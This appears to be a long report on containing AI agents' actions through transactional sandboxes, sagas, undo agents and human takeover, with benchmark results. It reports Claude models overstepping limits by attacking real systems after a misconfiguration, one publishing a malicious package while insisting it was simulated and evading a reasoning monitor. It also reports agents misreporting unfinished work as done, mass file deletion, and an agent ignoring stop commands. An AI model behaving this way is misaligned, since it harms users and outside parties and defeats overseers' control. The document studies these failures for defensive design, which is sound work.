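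Staging works for writing but not for reading, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. So YoloFS asks the user before a program reads sensitive files. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back an email.

### How Cordon handles a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stages both local changes and outside actions for an entire task. The system sits between the agent and its tools, where it can intercept each call before it takes effect.

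The paper's main example is an agent investigating an outage. One of the logs it reads contains an API key, which works like a password for software. The agent summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and drafts a message to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step is normal for this job, but together they could copy the key from the log into the chat.

Cordon handles the task as follows:

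1. It opens a transaction for the task and attaches every later tool call to it, including retries.
2. When the agent reads the log, Cordon gives the result an identifier and labels it as containing a secret.
3. When the agent summarises the log, Cordon records that the summary came from it.
4. When the agent writes the repair note, Cordon saves it in *shadow state*, a private version of the files. The agent can read the note there, but the real folder stays unchanged.
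5. When the agent sends the Slack message, Cordon puts it in an *outbox*, a queue for outside actions, and records its destination and its link to the summary.
6. Cordon checks the task as a whole. It then either commits the changes and releases the message, or aborts, which discards the note and cancels the message.

By the time the check runs, Cordon has recorded the chain from log to summary to message. Its rule forbids any chain from a secret to a destination that is not authorized to receive it. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would miss the key if the summary had encoded or reworded it.

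The rule can also stop harmless messages. "The payment service ran out of memory at 14:05" doesn't reveal the key, but the rule would still stop it if it came from the same log, because that log contains a secret. The on-call team would not get the message unless somebody authorised it.

Chen and colleagues write the commit condition as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The arrow means that transaction T can commit only if all three conditions on the right hold.

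| Term | Meaning | In the outage example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The transaction, including Cordon's record of the task | The whole investigation |
| Cₜ | The user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t | Diagnose the outage, post only to permitted channels, keep secrets inside |
| valid(T, Cₜ) | The task as a whole satisfies those constraints | No secret reaches a channel without authority to receive it |
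| staged(E) | Every external effect E is still in the outbox | The Slack message has not gone |
| recoverable(W, D) | Cordon can still undo the local writes W and deletions D | Cordon can discard the repair note |

Nine rules define a valid transaction. Under one rule, untrusted input, such as text from a web page, cannot justify a change to a sensitive file unless the transaction passes the check. Another limits each human approval to one action, one destination and one time period.

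Cordon records everything it is about to commit before it starts, so that it can recover if it crashes partway. If it crashes during the final check, it repeats the check. If it crashes after the check, it finishes the local changes if the files still match its list, and otherwise rolls them back. If it crashes in the middle of a command, a person may have to check the result, because Cordon can't determine how far the command got.

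Cordon does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that takes the same approach. If a crash leaves the outcome of an outside request unknown, the system keeps the outcome marked as unknown after restarting and doesn't blindly repeat the request.

### Cordon's test results

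Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work, with risks including leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions. They compared Cordon with a plain agent and with adapters, programs that imitate existing defences such as output filters and sandbox policies.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
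|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, the agent ran a helper command that looked routine but added data to a remote-login settings file. Neither the request nor the setup note the agent had read showed this. Cordon ran the command in shadow state, found the change and blocked it. In another workflow, a clean-up command deleted many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work. Cordon stopped it because the number of deletions exceeded a limit. The same limit would stop a legitimate clean-up of that size.

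The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the adapters, and the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The test shows that Cordon can enforce its own rules, but provides little evidence about harm that those rules don't describe. Chen and colleagues also tested each workflow with only one type of existing defence. A company that combined several would probably stop more than 14.

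Rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds across 15 trials. It left no stray changes, and the work could continue afterwards in all 15. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences because it doesn't cover untracked files.

Task time depended mostly on approvals. Without Cordon, the agent averaged 25.55 seconds per task. With Cordon, the average rose to 31.35 seconds when the tester approved every request and fell to 23.64 seconds when the tester rejected every risky one. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks took 25–28% less time with Cordon. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping unsafe runs early, so ordinary work would not necessarily get faster.

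Cordon did not noticeably lower the success rate on harmless tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the rate was 100% in both cases.

### Requests that need an outside reply

An outbox works well for a Slack message because the agent doesn't need a reply to finish its task. Many other requests are useful only for the reply. Suppose an agent has to book a flight, book a hotel near the airport for the night of arrival, and email both confirmation numbers to the traveller.

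If the flight booking goes into the outbox, the airline doesn't receive it while the agent is working. The agent gets back only a notice that its request is queued. The notice doesn't show whether a seat was available, so the agent can't tell which night to book at the hotel, and it has no confirmation number to put in the email. The airline won't issue that number until the booking commits, which can't happen until the agent has finished the task and passed the check.

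One way around this is a dry run, in which the service checks a request without carrying it out. The airline might confirm that the flight has a seat at $320, which is enough for the agent to choose the hotel night and for the final check to compare the cost with the budget. But the agent still has no confirmation number, and someone else could take the seat before the commit.

With a provisional hold, the airline reserves the seat for a limited time and gives the agent a reference, and the transaction later confirms or cancels the reservation. Strom and Yemini's patent includes an early version, in which an outside database carries out a request and then waits for a signal to commit or abort. The service has to support such holds, and the hold has to last longer than the task. If it expires while the agent waits for an approval, the agent loses the reservation. The hold is also a small outside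 effect, because nobody else can buy the seat while it lasts.

The operator can also divide the work into shorter transactions. The agent commits the flight booking, receives the real number, and uses it in a new transaction for the hotel and the email. If every hotel is then full, the flight is already booked. Each check also covers less of the agent's work, so if the outage agent read the log in one transaction and sent the Slack message in another, Cordon would miss the leak unless its record of the secret carried over.

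*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles each action according to its type. In its holiday example, reservations for a flight, a hotel and a car go through immediately, and the agent receives real confirmations. Atomix holds the confirmation email in a queue. If the flight step fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations already made. The companies see those reservations before the commit, and the hotel may charge a cancellation fee.

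To test the queue, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for instance because a later step failed. Atomix released none of these emails and delivered all 500 in a matching set of valid ones. A method that restored a checkpoint and repeated the agent's calls sent 200 of the 500 invalid emails. Two older transaction methods also blocked all 500, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

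Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Researchers disagree about whether a sent email is compensable or irreversible, and in a system like Atomix, that label determines whether a wrong message is held in the queue or sent immediately.

Another precaution is to leave irreversible actions until last. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working on shared data, does not send outside emails or make payments for an agent until all the agents ahead of it have committed. But a task with two irreversible actions can still end half done if the first succeeds and the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the software running the agent can't prevent this, because the outside services would have to coordinate their commits.

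The reply can also be misleading after the request has gone out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes services that carry out only part of a request but report success. In other cases the request succeeds, but an immediate check reads old data and finds nothing. If this happened with the flight, the agent might conclude the booking had failed and buy a second ticket.

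### Mistakes that pass the check

A final check catches only the errors its rules cover. In the migration example, an agent could stage all 600,000 records with the country codes missing from their phone numbers. If the rules covered only leaked secrets, missing authority and mass deletions, the check would pass these records and they would replace good data. Mohammadi and colleagues leave users to add their own checks that the content is correct. A rule that every phone number must begin with a country code would catch this error, but a user would have to anticipate the error to write the rule.

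Shadow state also goes out of date. Suppose an agent starts editing a price list at 9:00 and commits at 11:00, and a colleague changes some of the same prices at 10:00. The agent's version could overwrite the colleague's work. None of Cordon's nine rules requires the real files to be unchanged since the transaction began.

Zheng, Long and colleagues tested several ways to deal with such changes in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), using 16 types of operation on a real database. In one type, an agent is about to put a data snapshot into use because it has passed validation. Before the agent's write takes effect, somebody either adds a harmless audit note or records that the snapshot has now failed validation.

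Checking the snapshot just before the write was no better than not checking at all. When the researchers forced a change into the gap between the check and the write, 45.5% of decisions led to unsafe writes in both cases. That figure depends on how many harmful changes they included, so it doesn't show how often such collisions happen in practice. The unsafe writes disappeared when the database checked and wrote in a single operation, but the choice of check affected how much safe work it blocked:

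| Check made as part of the write | Share of harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% |
| Has this record's version number changed? | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% |

The last check is the most precise, but someone has to list the conditions it tests for. When the researchers added five hazards that were not on the list, the check missed all five.

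The version check can also fail if the language model supplies the version number. Some models supplied a number other than the one they had been given, and it sometimes matched the record's new version by chance. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when ordinary software recorded the number.

An agent's authority can also change while an action waits, which is why the constraints Cₜ in Cordon's formula refer to a particular time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action the agent carried out. In the other 5, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because somebody had rewritten the approved script.

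Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to meet every condition at the moment of the commit, because otherwise different approvals could each meet a different condition. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and somebody then edits the ticket, which makes it version 8. Another manager approves the change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still in force and the second names the current version, so software that checked for each of these separately would allow the change, although no approval in force covers version 8.

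All these checks apply only to actions that pass through the sandbox. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records that it crossed the boundary. But a tool's description may be incomplete. If a company's customer database sends an email whenever an address changes, Cordon would treat a request to change an address as only a record update, and the email would go out after the commit without passing through the outbox.

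### When the boundary is in the wrong place

A sandbox protects outside systems only if its boundary is where its operators think it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

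Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the isolation had worked. It also holds the models partly responsible. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another model realized that its surroundings were real and stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same exercise.

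An agent's belief about whether its environment is real therefore can't replace a working boundary. It can also mislead other safeguards. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Correcting the misconfiguration would not remove every risk of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

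A transactional sandbox can be misconfigured in the same way as an ordinary one, because its operators have to specify which actions stay inside and which go out. If they listed a real server as part of a simulation, requests to that server would run immediately instead of waiting in the outbox. The task record would describe those requests as local changes, and an abort would restore the agent's files but not undo its changes to the server.

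Such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search of old records had missed it. Operators can test the boundary before an agent starts work by having an ordinary program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside server they control. If the server receives anything, the boundary is open. They would need to repeat the test after every change to the network or the tools, since any such change could reopen the boundary.

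## Undo and compensating actions

Once a message or payment has left the outbox, nobody can cancel it, but a *compensating action* may still offset it without erasing the original, as when a shop refunds a payment. Compensation is a form of reversal and does not provide a fallback. For example, after an agent cancels a wrong flight, somebody still has to arrange the trip.

### The saga

To keep a transaction all-or-nothing, a database may have to lock the affected data until the transaction ends, which is impractical when a task takes hours or involves several companies. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for such tasks in 1987. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts it to AI agents.

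A saga splits a task into steps T₁ to Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating step, C₁ to Cₙ. Each step is a small transaction of its own and takes effect immediately. If step k + 1 fails, the software compensates for the finished steps in reverse order, so the whole sequence is:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because a failed transaction has no effect. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent that opened an account and then moved money into it has to move the money out before it can close the account.

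If every compensation works, the task never stays half finished. But other people and programs can see each step as soon as it takes effect, and they may act on it before the saga ends. The final state should be acceptable, but it may differ from the original. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, gives the example of a reversed bank transfer, which restores the balance but leaves two entries in the account's history.

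Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, explain why a system might use compensation instead of a stricter undo. The stricter method undoes every transaction that used the faulty data, then every transaction that used their results, and so on, possibly without limit. Compensation repairs only the original transaction and leaves other people's work in place.

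Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and whether to reverse either of these depends on the shop's policy. They judge the result by comparing it with what would have happened if the other transactions had run without the original one. Suppose a shop has five lamps and orders 20 more whenever its stock falls below five. A customer buys one and returns it the next day. The shop again has five lamps, but it has also ordered 20 that it would not have ordered without the sale, and it has to decide whether that difference matters.

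### A trip that falls through

Suppose an agent is arranging a visit to a client. It books a flight and a hotel, emails the client, and then tries to book a train for the last part of the journey.

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: Book a $400 flight | C₁: Cancel it for a $50 fee | A loss of $50 |
| T₂: Reserve a hotel with free cancellation | C₂: Cancel it | No cost |
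| T₃: Email the client the arrival time | C₃: Send a correction | The client knows about the cancelled visit |
| T₄: Book the train | None, because the train is full | No booking |

When T₄ fails, the software sends the correction, cancels the hotel and cancels the flight, and the airline refunds $350. The saga has worked as designed, but the traveller has $50 less than before and the client still knows about the visit. If the client had already turned down another appointment to make room for the visit, the correction doesn't restore that appointment.

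The order of the steps affects the loss. If the agent had reserved the hotel first and then tried the train, it would have had only a free reservation to cancel. It could also have left the email until last, as a transactional sandbox holds messages until the end. But dependencies limit how far an agent can reorder a task. In Chang and Geng's travel planner, flights come before final hotel bookings because the hotel dates depend on which flights are available.

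Undoing everything may also be the wrong response. A $30 bus from the airport would save the visit and avoid the cancellation fee. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), which proposes transactions for groups of agents, lists as an open question when software should roll back and when it should let the agent repair the unfinished work.

### SagaLLM's records

An agent can cancel a booking only if it still has the details, and language models lose track of details in long conversations. SagaLLM therefore stores them outside the conversation. It records the task's data, such as bookings, and logs every operation with its inputs, outputs and compensating action. It also tracks the dependencies between operations.

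Chang and Geng illustrate this with a $5,000 trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The saga has five steps: the outward flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and the flight home. If one booking fails, the dependency records show which others to cancel, and the planner revises only the affected part of the trip. SagaLLM also saves confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines, so the compensation can still run if the agent that made the booking is no longer available.

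Separate agents, each with its own short context, check plans against the recorded constraints. Chang and Geng support this part of the design with a test about a family dinner. They told Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, that a relative's flight would land three hours late. Its new plan left a turkey unattended in the oven, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner past its deadline, although all these constraints were in its context. The test is a good argument for keeping constraints outside the conversation. It provides little evidence about compensation, because the dinner plan involved no bookings to cancel.

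### STRATUS and the undo agent

Actions are often easier to undo in cloud computing than in travel, because many changes to a cloud system have an exact inverse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair failing cloud services without human help. A detection agent and a diagnosis agent examine the system but can't change it. A mitigation agent attempts repairs, and an undo agent reverses any that make the problem worse.

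To decide which repairs to keep, STRATUS measures how badly the system is doing:

μ = w₁ × A + w₂ × V + w₃ × L

Here μ is the severity, A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If all three are 1, a system with eight alerts, four broken guarantees and three unhealthy machines has a severity of 15. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

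The mitigation agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. It records the system's state, runs the commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent stops a service, updates it and restarts it. The severity rises from 15 to 22 while the service is off and then falls to 11, so the update stays. With a faulty update, the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

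Whenever the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS adds the action and the affected object's earlier state to a *stack*, a list that the undo agent works through from the newest entry to the oldest. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes make undoing changes easier because engineers describe the state they want and the platform adjusts the system to match. The agent can usually undo a change by giving the platform the earlier description.

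STRATUS guarantees that the severity, measured between transactions, never rises above its starting level. The proof is short, since each transaction either ends with the system no worse or puts it back as it was. It depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- Every transaction has a limited length.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.

Exact undo is the hardest of these to achieve. STRATUS rejects any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for application data and interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

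The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. Chen and colleagues treat the rise from 15 to 30 as hidden because no other agent acts until the undo is complete. But customers' requests to the service may fail while the faulty update is in place, and returning the severity to 15 doesn't complete those requests.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on simulated cloud failures from two benchmarks. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, it repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab (69.2%) and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50.0%). The best competing agents using the same model repaired 46.2% and 9.2%. With Llama 3.3, STRATUS's rates fell to 23.1% and 28.0%.

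They also removed parts of STRATUS to find out how much undo contributed on AIOpsLab:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo repaired only one more failure than a single attempt did, because each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one. This is the clearest evidence that undo helps an agent finish its work as well as limit damage, although the sample was only 13 problems.

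The ITBench result is weaker. In eight of its problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing programs one at a time, because the benchmark's artificial faults did not return after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that this may not work on real failures, since a restart does not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

### POLAR and recovery paths

SagaLLM and STRATUS undo actions after something has gone wrong. POLAR, from October 2026, checks whether an action can be undone before allowing it. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tools can reverse it and under what conditions. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of actions that would undo it and scores the sequence by its weakest step. If it finds no sequence, or the score is below 0.80, it blocks the call.

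An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1. If only compensation is possible, the score is:

score = confidence × (1 − loss)

The person who writes the entries sets both the confidence and the loss. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, a cancellation with a small fee scores 0.81 and passes. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks the booking. POLAR never tests the recovery sequence, so a passing score means only that the action appears to be reversible.

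Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They gave six models 150 runs in each setting and compared the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without POLAR:

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
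| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

POLAR helped the four weaker models with airline tasks and hindered the two stronger ones. Overall, it improved only 8 of the 18 combinations. In retail, it most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which its entries class as irreversible outside effects. Customers undo purchases by returning them, so POLAR was often blocking an undo because the return itself was irreversible.

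Even the airline gains may not come from searching for ways to undo changes. Kang and colleagues ran a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline entries contain none, so this version refused nearly every change. It raised the reward of Qwen3 8B by 0.087, against 0.080 for full POLAR in a comparable run. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may score better when its changes are blocked. The reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

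### Missing inverses, data and permissions

When an action has no inverse, the designer can sometimes replace it with a reversible one, as STRATUS does with file deletions. This works for systems the operator controls. No comparable substitute exists for sending a medical file to the wrong person, so the software can only refuse, wait or ask somebody. POLAR's retail results show how much legitimate work a strict refusal policy can block.

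An action may have an inverse that requires information nobody kept. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction*, a guide for software developers, notes that compensation depends on having enough information to undo each step, and that the logic varies by application. SagaLLM addresses the missing information by storing confirmation numbers, but these don't help if the hotel's free cancellation ended at 6 p.m. or the agent's access to the booking account has expired.

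Permission to undo an action is harder to preserve than the data needed to undo it. In the PocketOS case, the deleted database still existed, but the company's founder had no authority to restore it. POLAR can check at booking that a cancellation is possible, but the airline may change its rules, or an administrator may withdraw the agent's access, before the agent needs to cancel. An operator could reduce this risk by giving undo authority to a separate account that outlasts the agent's session. That account would need its own protection, because anyone who took it over could cancel legitimate bookings.

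### When somebody else has acted

Undoing an agent's action can erase changes that other people have made since. Suppose an account holds $200 and an agent credits it with $100 by mistake. The customer then deposits $50, bringing the balance to $350. Restoring the saved balance of $200 would wipe out the deposit, while subtracting $100 leaves $250, which is what the account would have held without the mistake.

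Subtraction works here because the two operations *commute*, meaning they give the same result in either order. This property is central to Korth and colleagues' theory of compensation. When operations commute, an undo can remove one and leave the other intact. Developers can therefore make some compensations safer by having them adjust the current value instead of restoring an old one.

Subtracting a mistaken credit doesn't help if the customer's action depended on the mistake. Suppose a bank wrongly credits $100 to an account, and the customer sees a balance of $300 and withdraws $280. Subtracting $100 from the remaining $20 would put the account at −$80. As Enterprise Integration Patterns explains, a bank may let the account go negative or try to collect the money, so the compensation turns into a dispute with a customer.

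STRATUS avoids conflicts between its own agents by letting only one of them make changes at a time. This lock does not stop a human engineer from changing the same service, and it would slow down a large group of agents. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes giving each task an identifier that follows it into every system it touches. Software could then find all of a task's changes and reverse them without affecting another agent's work. The software would restore an earlier version where a system keeps versions, and run a compensating action where it does not.

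An identifier shows which changes belong to a task, but not which other decisions relied on them. Every outside service must also accept and store the identifier. Researchers have studied coordinated rollback in databases and in cloud applications, but according to *Tracking State Footprints*, nobody has studied it across the mix of files, databases and web services that a single agent may change.

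### Uncertain steps and failed compensations

A saga assumes that the software can detect whether a step failed. Suppose the railway in the trip example sells the ticket but its reply gets lost. The saga treats T₄ as failed and cancels everything else, leaving the traveller with a train ticket for a cancelled trip.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents doing business tasks, such as renewing subscriptions and changing databases, cope when the reply to a completed action is lost. They ran every task in pairs, once normally and once with the reply missing. They calculated the recovery rate only from pairs in which the agent succeeded in the normal run, so that poor planning would not count as poor recovery. In 2,880 pairs with two small Llama models, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs but recovered from the missing reply in only 46.7% of the pairs that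 counted.

| Response to the missing reply | Recovery rate | Runs with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Consult a local log of actions | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Idempotency keys, the labels that let a service recognise a repeated request, prevented every duplicate on services that supported them, but only 3 of the 12 tasks used such a service. The log barely helped because it had no stored undo actions and no way to check with the service what had happened, so it usually repeated the request. With only 12 tasks, the differences between the methods could be due to chance. The gap between normal success and recovery also appeared with newer commercial models.

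The compensating action can also fail. Korth and colleagues require that once a compensation starts, it must finish, because aborting it would make no sense. But software can't force an airline's server to answer. Microsoft recommends making each compensating step safe to repeat. Cancelling a booking twice does no harm if the airline ignores the second request, but repeating a refund could pay the customer twice unless both requests carry the same idempotency key.

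Retrying a compensating action can overcome a temporary fault, but it can't help when an airline refuses to cancel a booking because the flight has departed. The remaining choices are then to accept the loss or give the case to a person. There is little evidence about how often compensating actions fail in practice. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation among the cases a benchmark should cover, but their experiments inject faults only into the original actions.

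### When the agent that erred writes the undo

If an agent misunderstood the task, its plan for undoing the damage may rest on the same misunderstanding. The agent in the migration example dropped the country codes without noticing, so its list of repairs would not include them.

STRATUS limits this risk by having its undo agent follow the stack without making judgments, so a faulty diagnosis can't distort the reversal. Chen and colleagues are considering letting a language model choose which actions to undo. That could save useful changes that the current system discards, but recovery would again depend on the model's judgment.

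*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing systems made of many small services, lets agents propose repairs but not run them directly. An agent must build its proposal from seven permitted kinds of action. A separate program, the microkernel, checks which services the proposal would affect, what it would do to them and whether it conflicts with other work. If the microkernel rejects it, the agent learns which rule it broke and can try again, up to three attempts in all. Another agent then reviews the proposals that pass.

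These checks can stop an agent from deleting a database when its task is to restart a web server, but they can't establish that the web server caused the problem. The reviewing agent might notice a wrong diagnosis, but if it runs on the same model and reads the same evidence, it may well make the same mistake.

### How rare rollback is, and how to show its limits

Few agent designs include any of these mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 of them, about 6%, had a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it.

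The 27 systems include some that restore an agent's memory, some that compensate for unfinished workflows, and some that undo outside effects. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the most important and the rarest, so the count probably overstates how many agents could cancel a wrong order. They also describe their collection as a map of one research area, not a census, and it provides little information about commercial products.

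Users therefore need to know which effects an undo button will not reverse. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an October 2026 interface for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Next to the live application, it lists the values the user wants, the facts the agent must not change, and what the screen currently shows. If a user postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but the flight booking should not.

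TaskVM marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. When the user asks for a rollback, a dialog shows which steps it would restore and flags the effects it can't compensate for automatically. Items the agent has changed irreversibly stay locked, with a label that gives the reason. But the warnings are only as accurate as the classification. TaskVM counts a mistaken notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation message. In the trip example, the dialog could offer to compensate for the email to the client without warning that the client would still know about the visit.

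In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that called for it. Two ordinary agents had no restore command, so they failed to restore it in any of their trials (3 for one and 5 for the other). Over the whole benchmark, TaskVM took about three times as long as the ordinary agent that planned before acting and 2.2 times as long as the one that didn't plan. This is partly because a separate component checks the screen before the task counts as complete.

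Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to supervise an agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded agent runs. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback in TaskVM, and two used it in the chat window.

Their interventions were no more successful, though. With each interface, 18 of the 35 scored interventions had produced the right result by the end of the trial. Participants were also overconfident with both. With TaskVM, they were 70% confident on average that they understood what the agent had changed, but they answered every question about it correctly only 57% of the time. With chat, the figures were 71% and 45%. Only a few participants answered these questions with both interfaces, so the narrower gap with TaskVM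 is weak evidence that it improves understanding.

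## Human takeover

Snapshots, transactional sandboxes and compensating actions limit or repair the effects of an agent's actions, but they don't finish its task. A person sometimes can, so human takeover is the only one of these four measures that can serve as a fallback. Taking over doesn't undo what the agent did, although the person may spend much of the time cleaning up.

### Approving, interrupting and taking over

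Supervising an agent can mean three different jobs, and somebody who can do one may be unable to do another. A manager can approve a refund without knowing how to issue one. The learned controller at the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi has a counterpart for each:

| Role | When the person acts | What the person can still prevent | Counterpart at Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before an action | The whole action | Operators entered the AI's recommendations by hand if they accepted them |
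| Interruption | During a run | Anything the agent has not yet done | Operators switch the AI off |
| Takeover | After the agent has stopped | Further harm from an unfinished task | Operators move the two valves themselves |

An operator who switches a control loop to manual interrupts the controller and takes over its work in one step. The operator also has help that an agent's supervisor often lacks. A live display shows the temperature, its target and the valve position, and alarms sound when a measurement passes a limit. The process keeps running while the operator thinks, because the valve holds its last position and the other loops still work. In a plant that regularly uses manual control, the operator has also had practice.

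An agent's supervisor may see only the commands it issues. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of file misuse, of which 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants understood agents mainly through the outputs, changes and logs they could inspect, and were less sure what happened out of view.

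Few developers keep records that would help a person take over from an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing the agents' actions. Users may also not know that they need to step in, since 41% said that agents often reported work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

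### Damage before the stop

When an agent does harm at a steady rate, the loss depends on how long a person takes to stop it:

damage before the stop = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the timing of the accident described earlier, in which Claude Code followed links out of a folder of copies and deleted 48,218 live files. The deletion took 103 seconds, an average of 468 files a second. If the developer had needed 12 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 3 to stop it, Claude Code would already have deleted about 9,360 files. In a full minute, it would have deleted about 28,000.

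Even someone watching the screen might not have noticed the problem within 12 seconds. TechRadar reports that the clean-up removed about 55,550 files. The developer wanted about 7,300 of them gone, so a rapid series of deletions would have looked normal. This was also one of eleven repair jobs, and the other ten went smoothly. The agent reported the damage only after the deletion, in a message that included the words "stop and read this". The details come from a single Reddit post that is no longer online, and the average doesn't show any change in speed.

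When errors develop more slowly, most of the delay before a person stops the agent comes from noticing the problem. Suppose the agent in the migration example converts 100 records a second. If somebody noticed the missing country codes at 600,000 records, the agent would already have been running for 100 minutes. Taking another 20 seconds to decide and stop it would add only 2,000 faulty records.

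Stopping an agent can also take longer than expected. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* describes a February 2026 case involving Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, and the agent OpenClaw. The agent had worked correctly on a test email account, but when Yue connected it to her main Gmail account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued despite her commands to stop. Unlike a typed command, ending the agent's process or withdrawing its access to the mailbox doesn't depend on the agent complying.

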